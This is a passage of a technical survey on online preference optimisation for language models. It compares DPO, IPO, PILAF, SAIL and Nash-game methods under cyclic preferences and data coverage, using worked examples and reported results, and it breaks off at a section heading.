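The squared loss in this table has a target margin of 1/β, twice the usual IPO target, so its β is twice the β of the IPO loss used so far. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) is an older method whose loss is flat once the margin is large enough. The Savage loss is not convex, since it is concave below x = −log 2, but the calculation needs only its derivatives at zero.

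When the policy is far from the reference, the shape of f at large margins matters more. If y always wins, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep increasing its margin, but with smaller and smaller gradients. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop increasing the margin once it reaches a finite value, and the squared loss reduces the margin if it overshoots its target. Tang and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss needs a larger β than the squared loss for the same amount of regularisation.

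Their experiments support this, although they used fixed datasets. They trained summarisation models with each loss over a range of β and judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The losses reached similar peak win rates, but the squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10. Curvature at zero cannot explain the whole gap in β, because the exponential loss has the same KL weight near the reference as the squared loss. The behaviour at large margins is a more likely cause.

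The squared margin acts as a KL penalty only on pairs freshly sampled from the current policy. Tang and colleagues show in a toy problem with mixtures of Gaussians that, when the samples come from another distribution, the squared penalty can have local minima far from the reference, so reducing it may not reduce the KL divergence.

### Where online DPO stops

Swapping the roles of y and y' turns the expected direction into

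2β E_{y∼π}[ s(y) ( p(y ≻ π) − q(y) ) ],

where q(y) is the average of σ(βh(y, y')) over y' drawn from π. This is the win rate that the policy implies for y against itself. If the policy can adjust each probability freely, training stops when p(y ≻ π) = q(y) for every response.

Under Bradley–Terry, the KL-regularised optimum π* meets this condition because its margins satisfy βh = Δ, which makes the weight zero on every pair. Calandriello and colleagues use this to prove that π* is stationary for DPO under any sampling distribution, including online sampling. If the distribution is fixed and covers every response, π* is the only solution. If the oracle returns probabilities, the gradient at π* also has no noise, whereas the gradient of online IPO at its own stationary point is generally zero only on average.

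Large gaps thus affect how training proceeds but not its optimum, provided that Bradley–Terry holds and the policy can represent π*. This is especially clear in a different version of online DPO, analysed in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), which repeatedly refits the policy to all comparisons gathered so far. With exact minimisation, this is the same as refitting a reward model and computing its KL-regularised optimum. The equivalence does not extend to approximate training, such as taking a single gradient step per batch.

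When the oracle's preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, no policy matches the oracle on every pair, and the stationary point depends on which pairs the policy samples. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.8. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry would require 0.94 for the third. With a uniform reference and β = 1, DPO on uniformly sampled pairs converges to probabilities of (0.66, 0.25, 0.09) for A, B and C, while online DPO converges to about (0.68, 0.20, 0.12).

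The same dependence arises when the policy is too restricted to represent π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO fits the oracle's preferences as closely as the policy allows, measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Online sampling puts most of that weight on responses the policy currently produces.

Online IPO usually stops somewhere else. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses it never shares a stationary point with online DPO at the same β, except when p = ½. The reason is visible in the margins, which are

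log[p/(1 − p)]/β for DPO and (p − ½)/β for IPO.

For p = 0.8, β = 1 and a uniform reference, online DPO gives the better response 80% of the probability and online IPO gives it 57%.

With only two responses, this difference is purely one of scale, and dividing IPO's β by 4.6 would remove it. With three, rescaling is not enough in general. If A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and the reference is uniform, online DPO with β = 1 stops at (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), where the log-ratios between neighbours are equal. IPO could stop there only if the gaps in win rate were also equal, but they are 0.224 and 0.177, so no choice of β makes IPO stop there. Exceptions exist outside Bradley–Terry. For example, with rock-paper-scissors preferences and a uniform reference, the uniform policy is stationary for both methods.

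In the summarisation experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, online IPO beat online DPO in 61% of comparisons. The two behaved very similarly for small β, but IPO's performance fell much faster as β grew. This is consistent with IPO's stronger penalty, but one task with a small model isn't enough to establish which stationary point is preferable.

### PILAF: choosing pairs to match the reward gradient

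The gradient of the DPO loss differs from the reward gradient because σ flattens at large margins. *PILAF* (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback; Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by sampling pairs with large margins more often. It changes the loss only by adding a weight for each prompt.

The exact version, T-PILAF, defines two variants of the current policy:

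π⁺(y) ∝ π(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^β and π⁻(y) ∝ π(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^(−β).

The first exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second partly undoes it. (π⁻ is the mixture that IPO-MD samples from, with α = β.) Let Z⁺ and Z⁻ be the sums that normalise them. For each prompt, T-PILAF then works as follows:

1. With probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), draw one response from π⁺ and the other from π⁻.
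2. Otherwise, draw both from π.
3. Ask the oracle for a label and apply the DPO loss.

The proof rests on one cancellation. Averaged over the two orders, a pair's probability under this scheme, relative to sampling both responses from π, is

(2 + e^(βh) + e^(−βh)) / (2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻)) = 1 / (2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) σ'(βh)),

because σ'(x) = 1/(2 + e^x + e^(−x)). The extra sampling divides the DPO weight by the slope of σ at the current margin. Under Bradley–Terry,

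( σ(Δ) − σ(βh) ) / σ'(βh) ≈ Δ − βh,

which is the weight in the two-sided reward estimator. For a single prompt, the expected direction is therefore

β/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) ∇J + error.

The extra weight in the loss replaces 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ with its average across prompts. The error is at most a constant times the average of (Δ − βh)² over pairs from π.

Ordinary sampling needs both Δ and βh to be small, whereas T-PILAF needs only their difference to be small. Suppose Δ = 3 and the policy has reached βh = 2.5. The small-gap formula predicts a weight of 0.125, but the DPO weight is 0.028. Dividing that weight by the sigmoid's slope at βh gives 0.41, close to the ideal 0.5. At the start of training, however, π⁺ and π⁻ both equal π, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling, and the example with rewards 10, 1 and 0 gives the same result as before. The constant in the bound also contains e^(2R), where R is the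 largest absolute reward, so the theorem guarantees little when rewards are large and the policy is far from fitting them.

Feng and colleagues also give a statistical argument for PILAF. A label is most informative when the two responses are similar in quality but have very different gradients. PILAF oversamples pairs in which one response is strongly predicted to be preferred. Each of these labels carries less information, but their larger number makes up for this. As a result, near the optimum, the remaining estimation error is smallest in the directions where errors would reduce J the most.

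The practical version makes two simplifications. It replaces Z⁺ and Z⁻ with 1, so half the pairs come from π⁺ and π⁻, and it builds those distributions token by token. If ℓ_θ and ℓ_ref are the logits of the policy and the reference, the next token comes from a softmax of

(1 + β)ℓ_θ − βℓ_ref for π⁺, or (1 − β)ℓ_θ + βℓ_ref for π⁻.

The stated reason for dropping the constants is that a small β keeps exp(βu) close to 1, where u is the log-ratio of a response. This is doubtful, because at the optimum βu equals the true reward up to a constant, whatever β is. And if exp(βu) were close to 1, the two variants would hardly differ from π and the method would have almost no effect.

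The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B, first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The oracle was a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model that returned only labels. β was 0.1. The iterative setting generated the pairs for each next round of training in a whole pass over the prompts, while the online setting used new pairs at every step. The comparisons began after an initial phase of training because PILAF has no effect before then.

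| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | J | Online: reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from π | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| One from π, one from π_ref | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The "best and worst" method ranks candidates by the policy's own implied reward, and the method that takes one response from π_ref also modifies the loss. Its online J should be −8.07, given the reward and KL in the table, which still puts it last.

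PILAF has the highest J in both settings. Online, nearly all of its lead over ordinary sampling comes from a lower KL divergence, and the rewards are almost equal. A larger β might also have lowered the KL, but all the runs used the same β. In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and so with about 40% fewer labels. But a PILAF pair takes an average of three forward passes per token position instead of two, so generation compute falls by closer to 10%. When Feng and colleagues started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset, PILAF again ended with higher reward and much lower KL than ordinary sampling.

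The method also needs a policy or an implied reward that it can evaluate token by token. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that this kind of logit mixing works with a separately trained reward model only if that model provides token-level rewards.

### SAIL: differentiating through the sampler

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue in *SAIL* (Self-Improving Alignment) that freezing the sampler leads to worse alignment because it ignores how the reward affects the data. SAIL starts from two nested problems. The outer problem fits a reward model to comparisons, and the inner problem finds the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty. That policy generates the responses being compared, so changing the reward also changes the data.

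Solving the nested problem directly would require second derivatives. They avoid this with DPO's substitution for the reward, which leaves a single objective:

maximise E_{y,y'∼π}[ log σ(βh(y_w, y_l)) ].

This is the online DPO objective without the stop-gradient. Write F for the average of log σ(βh(y_w, y_l)) over the oracle's two possible labels. The product rule gives

∇ Σ π(y)π(y')F = E[∇F] + E[ (s(y) + s(y')) F ].

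The first term is the online DPO direction. The second has the same form as the extra term for the squared losses with an unfrozen sampler, and acts as a policy gradient in which F is the reward for producing the pair.

The extra term favours pairs that the oracle judges decisively and whose outcome the policy already predicts. This is because F, which is always negative, equals minus the sum of the entropy of the oracle's answer and the KL divergence between the oracle's and the policy's probabilities. The term therefore favours a good response paired with a bad one over two equally good responses. Ding and colleagues say that it encourages the policy to explore by generating responses that are as diverse as possible, but it favours only this particular kind of variety. At π = π_ref, every pair has F = −log 2, so the term averages to zero and adds only noise.

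Later in training it changes the policy that training converges to. In the two-response problem with p = 0.8, a uniform reference and β = 1, online DPO stops at the regularised optimum, π(a) = 80%. At that point F is higher for a mixed pair (−0.50) than for two identical responses (−0.69), so producing the worse response more often improves the objective, as with unfrozen online IPO. SAIL's optimum is therefore lower, at π(a) ≈ 72%. The gap is wider with β = 0.1, where online DPO approaches 99.9999% and SAIL's objective peaks at about 82%.

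So even when Bradley–Terry holds and the policy can represent π*, SAIL's exact objective does not lead to π*, while the frozen sampler it replaces does. Ignoring the data's dependence on the policy introduces no bias in this case. When the policy can't represent π*, both methods reach a compromise, and the derivation gives no reason to expect a higher reward from SAIL's.

The objective is also harder to optimise. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study policies whose logits are linear in fixed features of length at most 1. They prove that the objective is strongly concave, with a single peak, while β times the parameters' distance from their starting point stays below about 0.174, but they have no guarantee beyond that. The two-response problem suggests that the difficulty is real. Its objective equals −log 2 at the reference, rises,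 then falls and levels off at −log 2 as the policy becomes certain, and a concave function cannot level off after it has begun to fall. They restore concavity by adding a large enough penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one. This penalty also pulls the optimum closer to the reference.

Another version of SAIL needs no oracle during training and takes some labels from the policy's own implied probabilities, which adds a third gradient term. If all the labels came from the policy, the average of log σ(βh(y_w, y_l)) would be minus the entropy of σ(βh), and raising it would push every margin further from zero in its current direction. Only the preferences in the original dataset can correct a mistaken ranking. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) keeps an external oracle and adds a penalty for its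 possible errors, which the discussion of judge errors covers.

In practice, Ding and colleagues mix at most about 30% new samples into a fixed dataset and multiply the added gradient by 0.2 or 0.3. On Llama-3 8B, the win rate was 39.1% for offline DPO, 47.2% for SAIL with labels from a reward model, and 50.4% for SAIL with the policy's own labels on new responses. A version that uses less compute by relabeling only the dataset's responses scored 36.4%, below offline DPO. In tests on a smaller model, training with the policy's own labels on new responses could become unstable with a larger share of new samples or a gradient coefficient above 0.4.

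These gains may partly reflect fresh responses rather than differentiating through the sampler, because the two better versions of SAIL used fresh responses and the main baseline, DPO on a fixed dataset, did not. Comparing them with online DPO on the same mixture of old and new pairs, with the coefficient of the extra term set to zero, would separate the two effects.

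## Cyclic preferences and the choice of opponent

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. A Bradley–Terry reward would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) to each equal log 4. But these differences add up to zero, not 3 log 4 (about 4.2). Replacing σ with another curve does not help, because any model in which the higher score wins more than half the time would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

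A reward model trained on such comparisons still returns scores, but they depend on how often each pair appears in the training data. If the three pairs are equally common, the maximum-likelihood fit gives all three responses the same score. If A–B and B–C pairs each make up 45% of the data and A–C pairs only 10%, the fitted scores for A, B and C are log 4, log 2 and 0. This model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when in fact C beats A 80% of the time.

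Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

### The preference game

Without a reward to maximise, one option is to look for a policy that no other policy beats. Munos and colleagues set this up as a game. Two players choose policies π and π', and the first receives

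p(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref),

where p(π ≻ π') is the win rate of π against π'. The second player receives one minus this amount. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The game is symmetric, so there is an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy.

Without the penalty (β = 0), the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium always gives that response, which under Bradley–Terry is the one with the highest reward. In a three-way cycle, it gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so equal margins give each response a probability of one third. If A beats B with probability 0.8, but B beats C and C beats A with probability only 0.6, the equilibrium probabilities for A, B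 and C are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). A has the highest average win rate but a probability of only 0.2, because a policy that always gave A would lose to C 60% of the time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls the equilibrium policy the minimax winner and uses cycles with unequal margins as test problems.

The equilibrium also changes gradually with the population. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of rater each hold one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle. Maximising a fitted reward always produces a single response when one type is slightly rarer than the others, but a different one when that type is slightly more common. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response a probability close to a third.

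With the penalty, the promise is weaker. The equilibrium policy π* wins against π' with probability at least

½ − β [ KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ],

so it may lose to a policy that has moved further from the reference.

### A best response to itself

Against a fixed opponent μ, the best policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β), as in the earlier derivation for win rates. At a symmetric equilibrium, each player's policy is the best response to an identical copy. Putting μ = π gives

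π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π)/β ).

The first formula can be evaluated directly. In the second, π appears on both sides, so finding it requires training. The self-play gradient is zero at that solution, so online IPO, which has the same expected gradient, also stops there.

Only one policy satisfies the condition. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both do. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives, up to a constant,

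log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = [ p(y ≻ π₁) − p(y ≻ π₂) ]/β.

Multiplying both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and summing over y turns the left side into KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). The right side is zero, because p(y ≻ y') − ½ changes sign when y and y' swap places. Both divergences must then be zero, so π₁ = π₂.

The choice of opponent can matter a great deal when preferences are cyclic. With the 0.8 cycle, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the best response to an opponent that always gives A puts 95% of its probability on C. That policy loses to B 77% of the time. The self-play solution is uniform, and no policy beats it more than half the time.

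### Opponents that mix policy and reference

Between a frozen copy of the policy and a fixed reference lies the geometric mixture from which IPO-MD samples both responses, m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−α) π_ref(y)^α. Nash-MD-PG, the one-sided method of Munos and colleagues, samples only the opponent from m. As Calandriello and colleagues show, both have the fixed point

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ m)/β ).

Setting α = 0 gives self-play, and α = 1 gives the best response to π_ref.

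The two gradients differ when α is above zero, because IPO-MD weights each response y by its probability under m instead of π. Compared with Nash-MD-PG, this multiplies the response's weight by a factor proportional to (π_ref(y)/π(y))^α. With α = 0.25, the factor for a response that training has made one-eighth as likely is about 1.7 times the factor for one whose probability has not changed. The factor can change how training reaches the fixed point, but not the fixed point itself.

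Raising the fixed-point equation to the power 1 − α and multiplying by π_ref^α gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (1 − α) p(y ≻ m)/β ),

which is the equilibrium condition for a game with penalty weight β/(1 − α). The mixture, not the trained policy, therefore solves a preference game, and that game has a stronger penalty. The table shows this for the 0.8 cycle with reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and β = 0.1.

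| α | Trained policy (A, B, C) | Mixture it plays against | Penalty weight in the mixture's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.47, 0.12, 0.41) | (0.47, 0.12, 0.41) | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | (0.40, 0.03, 0.57) | (0.66, 0.06, 0.28) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.49, 0.01, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | infinite |

The mixture moves steadily towards the reference as α rises, but the trained policy does not. For larger α, the policy almost never produces B because the opponent rarely produces C, the response that B beats.

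Sampling from m exactly is infeasible for a language model. Both papers instead mix the logits token by token, as PILAF does. This produces a different distribution, so the result about the mixture holds only approximately in practice.

The experimental evidence for mixing is inconsistent. On summarisation, Munos and colleagues found that Nash-MD-PG with α = 0.125 beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and the best response to the reference in 84%. On a similar task, Calandriello and colleagues found no clear difference between online IPO and IPO-MD (51.5% to 48.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points). Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately, whereas Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their game-based methods, so part of the advantage Munos and colleagues found may have come from settings that suited mixing. Both papers used PaLM 2 as the judge.

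### Why self-play can circle

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) observes that self-play assumes transitivity, so that a new version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails when the versions form a cycle.

Take the simplest self-play rule without a penalty,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η p(y ≻ π_t) ),

where η is the step size. This is the idealised update behind SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). Starting from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) in the 0.8 cycle, the win rates are 0.5, 0.425 and 0.575, so C grows. Once C is common, B starts to win more often and grows in turn, and then A does. For very small steps, the product π(A)π(B)π(C) stays constant, so the policy travels round a closed loop. With larger steps the product falls, and the policy spirals outwards, away from the equilibrium.

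The average of the policies still converges. With a suitable step size, the rule has low regret, which means that over T rounds no fixed response would have won more than about √T extra comparisons against the same opponents. The policy's own total is exactly T/2, because it always plays a copy of itself. Every response y therefore satisfies

p(y ≻ π̄) ≤ ½ + (a constant)/√T,

where π̄ is the average of the T policies, and no response can beat π̄ by much. To use π̄, however, a developer has to store every past model and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the parameters is cheaper but produces a different policy.

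The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards π_ref, and with small enough steps the circle becomes an inward spiral. With large steps, the policy may still not converge. If each round solves for the exact best response to the previous policy, with a uniform reference, small deviations from equilibrium in the 0.8 cycle shrink only when β is above 0.173. At β = 0.1 they grow by a factor of 1.73 per round. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, reject this greedy strategy as unstable and limit how far the policy can move in each round.

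### Guarantees for the last policy

Their method, INPO, adds a second KL term that keeps the new policy close to the current one. The target for each round is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ) exp( η p(y ≻ π_t) ).

Training reaches it by minimising an IPO loss on pairs sampled from π_t, with the mixture of π_t and π_ref replacing the reference and a target margin of η/2. This needs only one label per pair, whereas SPPO has to estimate each response's win rate from several samples.

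The exact version of Nash-MD differs only in using the mixture with α = ηβ as the opponent instead of π_t. With a constant step size, it therefore stops at the fixed point for that α rather than the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium by shrinking η, and therefore α, to zero.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) counters the circling with a trial step. The method measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the real step. Near the equilibrium of the 0.8 cycle, with η = 1 and no penalty, an ordinary step increases the distance from equilibrium by about 1.5%, while an extragradient step reduces it by about 1.5%.

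*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) first approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, then makes the resulting policy the new reference and repeats. These successive solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. The moving reference has the same side effect as in REBEL, since nothing permanently ties the policy to the original model.

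*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), another look-ahead method, without a penalty.

The table gives the guarantees for exact updates after T steps. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Without a penalty, it is twice the amount by which the best opponent's probability of beating the policy exceeds ½.

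| Method | Equilibrium it approaches | Rate | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | original game | duality gap ε after about 1/ε² steps | average |
| Nash-MD | penalised game | KL at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) | last |
| INPO | penalised game | KL at most 32C²/(β²(T + 1)) | last |
| MPO, fixed reference | penalised game | KL shrinks by 1/(1 + ηβ) per step | last |
| EGPO | penalised game | KL bound shrinks by 1 − ηβ per step | last |
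| OMWU | original game | exponential after an initial phase | last |

These rates are less useful for language models than they look. With β = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 exact updates. The constant C in INPO's bound depends on a limit on the log-ratios throughout training, and Zhou, Fazel and Du point out that nobody has verified this limit. EGPO's theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. For text, N is so large that the guaranteed progress per step is practically zero. The OMWU result requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Every response must then win exactly half the time against that equilibrium, which is impossible if even one response is gibberish.

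Gradient noise adds another limit. If the estimated win rates have errors with variance parameter σ², EGPO's bound on the expected divergence from the equilibrium is

KL₀ (1 − ηβ)^T + 4σ² log(3N)/β,

where KL₀ is the divergence at the start. The first term vanishes with training but the second does not, and reducing β tenfold makes it ten times larger. Only less noisy estimates, for example from larger batches, bring it down.

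These analyses treat the probability of each response as a separate quantity to adjust. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study noisy gradient steps on a policy's parameters, which is closer to real training. For online IPO, they prove that the last policy converges if β is large enough and the batch size grows in proportion to the number of steps. Batches have to grow because the best response to the policy changes whenever the policy does, which adds noise that a fixed objective would not have. In the simplest case, a softmax with one parameter per response, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons.

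Adding a penalty towards a recent policy removes the minimum on β. Each stage then has a stronger total penalty and is easier to solve, while the final target stays the same. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated average of past parameters as the recent policy. On synthetic games with neural policies, it came closer to equilibrium than EGPO, Nash-MD, online IPO and online DPO.

Training may also never try the responses that matter. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the inefficiency of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially in 1/β when they rely on policy updates alone for exploration. Its method, ENPO, explores deliberately and avoids this growth.

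### Whether cycles matter in practice

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) provide the clearest evidence of cycles in model judgments in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items, varying the wording and showing each pair in both orders. The tasks covered jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

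They test whether the choices could come from a single ranking plus independent noise. Under such a ranking, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. All the models violated this rule significantly, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one, but one ranking was enough in several cases, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. The rule can also be violated without a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, but A beats C with probability 0.7, a reward could still rank the three items correctly.

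Cycles are less common in judgments of actual answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so some of these cycles could be noise around near-ties. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally less transitive when the models it compared were closely matched, which supports this reading. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout.

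This pattern favours a reward model. If better judges produce fewer cycles, many cycles are errors, and an equilibrium policy would reproduce them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds negligible intransitivity when a judge scores responses one at a time. It treats transitivity as a mark of a capable judge in the absence of a dataset of genuinely intransitive human preferences. Zhang and colleagues' cyclic test sets don't provide such a dataset, because they built each cycle from UltraFeedback ratings by switching the criterion from one link to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. The sets test whether a model can represent cycles, but they don't measure how often raters produce them.

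When a population is divided, a reward model's single score also hides the disagreement, which the equilibrium would represent by giving each group's preferred response some of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes a middle course by splitting preferences into a reward part and a cyclic part. It also lets the preference model change during training, so the oracle is no longer fixed. It proves that the average policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T if the preference model settles quickly enough.

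Training results suggest that handling cycles is not the main source of improvement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model with two algorithms and two judges, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model:

| Algorithm | AlpacaEval 2.0, reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0, preference model | Arena-Hard, reward model | Arena-Hard, preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
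| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% | 37.8% |

Switching from iterative DPO to INPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval by 9.3 points even with the reward model, whose preferences cannot be cyclic. Using the preference model instead added another 5 points, but that may be only because it was more accurate.

Other results are consistent with this. Tiapkin and colleagues found that online DPO, which does not seek the equilibrium, beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons on Gemma-3-4B, although Nash Prox beat both (53.4% against DPO and 56.3% against IPO). *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, a method derived from the same game. The practical version raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate from 31.7% to 45.3%, but it is a form of iterative DPO and lacks the theory's guarantees. The paper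 reports only single runs and used GPT-4o as both teacher and final judge.

The choice of opponent can matter even when cycles do not. In safety training of Gemma-2B, Wang and colleagues compared three rounds of MPO with a version without self-play that used the same number of prompts. GPT-4o preferred the MPO model to the starting model in 79.5% of cases. It preferred the version without self-play to the starting model in 30.1% of cases and judged more than half to be ties. Wang and colleagues describe this weaker result as overfitting to the opponent. But MPO replaces the reference whenever it replaces the opponent, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from its starting point.

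## What a fixed set of comparisons can identify

If a response appears in no pair in a fixed dataset, the loss does not determine its probability, however large the dataset is. If the response appears rarely, the loss determines its probability in principle, but the estimate is imprecise.

### Responses that never appear

Suppose responses A, B and C have Bradley–Terry rewards 2, 1 and 0, the reference is uniform and β = 1. The dataset contains only pairs of A and B. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the margin h(A, B), and it is lowest when the margin is 1. Any policy that gives A about 2.7 times as often as B therefore minimises the loss, whatever it does with C. Three of these policies, with their KL-regularised reward J, are:

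| Probabilities of A, B, C | J |
|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.31 |
| 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 1.21 |
| 0.007, 0.003, 0.99 | −1.02 |

The first is the best policy π*. The last almost always gives the worst response and is much worse than the untrained reference, for which J = 1. Calandriello and colleagues prove more generally that if the sampler gives some responses zero probability, infinitely many policies minimise the DPO loss, and some of them give the sampled responses arbitrarily little probability. The IPO loss has the same problem, and so does a reward model fitted to these pairs, since any score for C fits equally well.

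About 2% of new pairs sampled from the last policy would compare C with A or B, and the oracle would usually prefer A or B to C. A policy can therefore minimise the offline loss without being a stationary point of online DPO.

A dataset can also contain every response and still leave some relative probabilities undetermined. If it compares A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the loss fixes the relative probabilities within each pair but not between the pairs.

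In practice, the training procedure selects one of the minimisers. If each response has its own logit, a DPO step on A and B raises one logit, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. From the uniform reference, this leads to (0.51, 0.19, 0.31), so C loses a little probability, but far less than it should. With a reference of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13 because B loses more probability than A gains, although π* would give C only 0.03. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation with 500 separate responses, half of them missing from the data, in which DPO raised the average probability of the missing ones.

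### Responses that rarely appear

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so pairs sampled from it would eventually include every response. However, this would take too many pairs to be practical.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the sampler produces the better one with probability 0.01. A pair contains both with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so only about 20 of 1,000 pairs carry information about which is better. If the oracle prefers the better response 80% of the time, the true log-odds are 1.39, and an estimate from 20 labels has a standard error of about 0.56. A sampler that produced both responses equally often would give about 500 useful pairs and a standard error of 0.11. The skewed sampler needs about 25,000 pairs to reach the same standard error.

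A small β magnifies the error, because DPO divides the estimated log-odds by β to get the margin. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.56 in the log-odds changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of about 275. In a small dataset, the rare response may not appear at all. If we draw 100 pairs from the skewed sampler, there is about a 14% chance that none contains both responses, in which case the data again can't identify the preference between them.

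### Four measures of coverage

Coverage describes how well μ, the distribution that supplies the pairs, represents the responses that matter. The definitions differ mainly in which policies μ has to cover. In each definition, a smaller constant C means better coverage.

- **Global coverage** requires π(y)/μ(y) ≤ C for every response y and every policy π that training might produce.
- **Local coverage** requires the same bound only for policies with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ, where κ is a chosen limit.
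- **Single-policy coverage** concerns one policy π, usually a good one that training should match. Its constant is C = E_{y∼π}[π(y)/μ(y)].
- **Feature coverage** describes each response by a vector of d features, φ(y), and compares how much these vary. If V(π) is the covariance matrix of φ(y) under π, the constant is the smallest C for which the variance under π is at most C times the variance under μ in every direction.

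For the skewed sampler above, the global constant is 1/0.01 = 100. If the sampler is also the reference, the local constant for κ = 1 is about 36. For a target policy that produces both responses equally often, the single-policy and feature constants are both about 25. The skewed sampler needs more pairs than a balanced one by the same factor.

Feature coverage can be good even when some responses are missing, because responses with similar features provide information about one another. The other three constants are infinite if μ never produces a response that a relevant policy does.

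### A lower bound for every offline method

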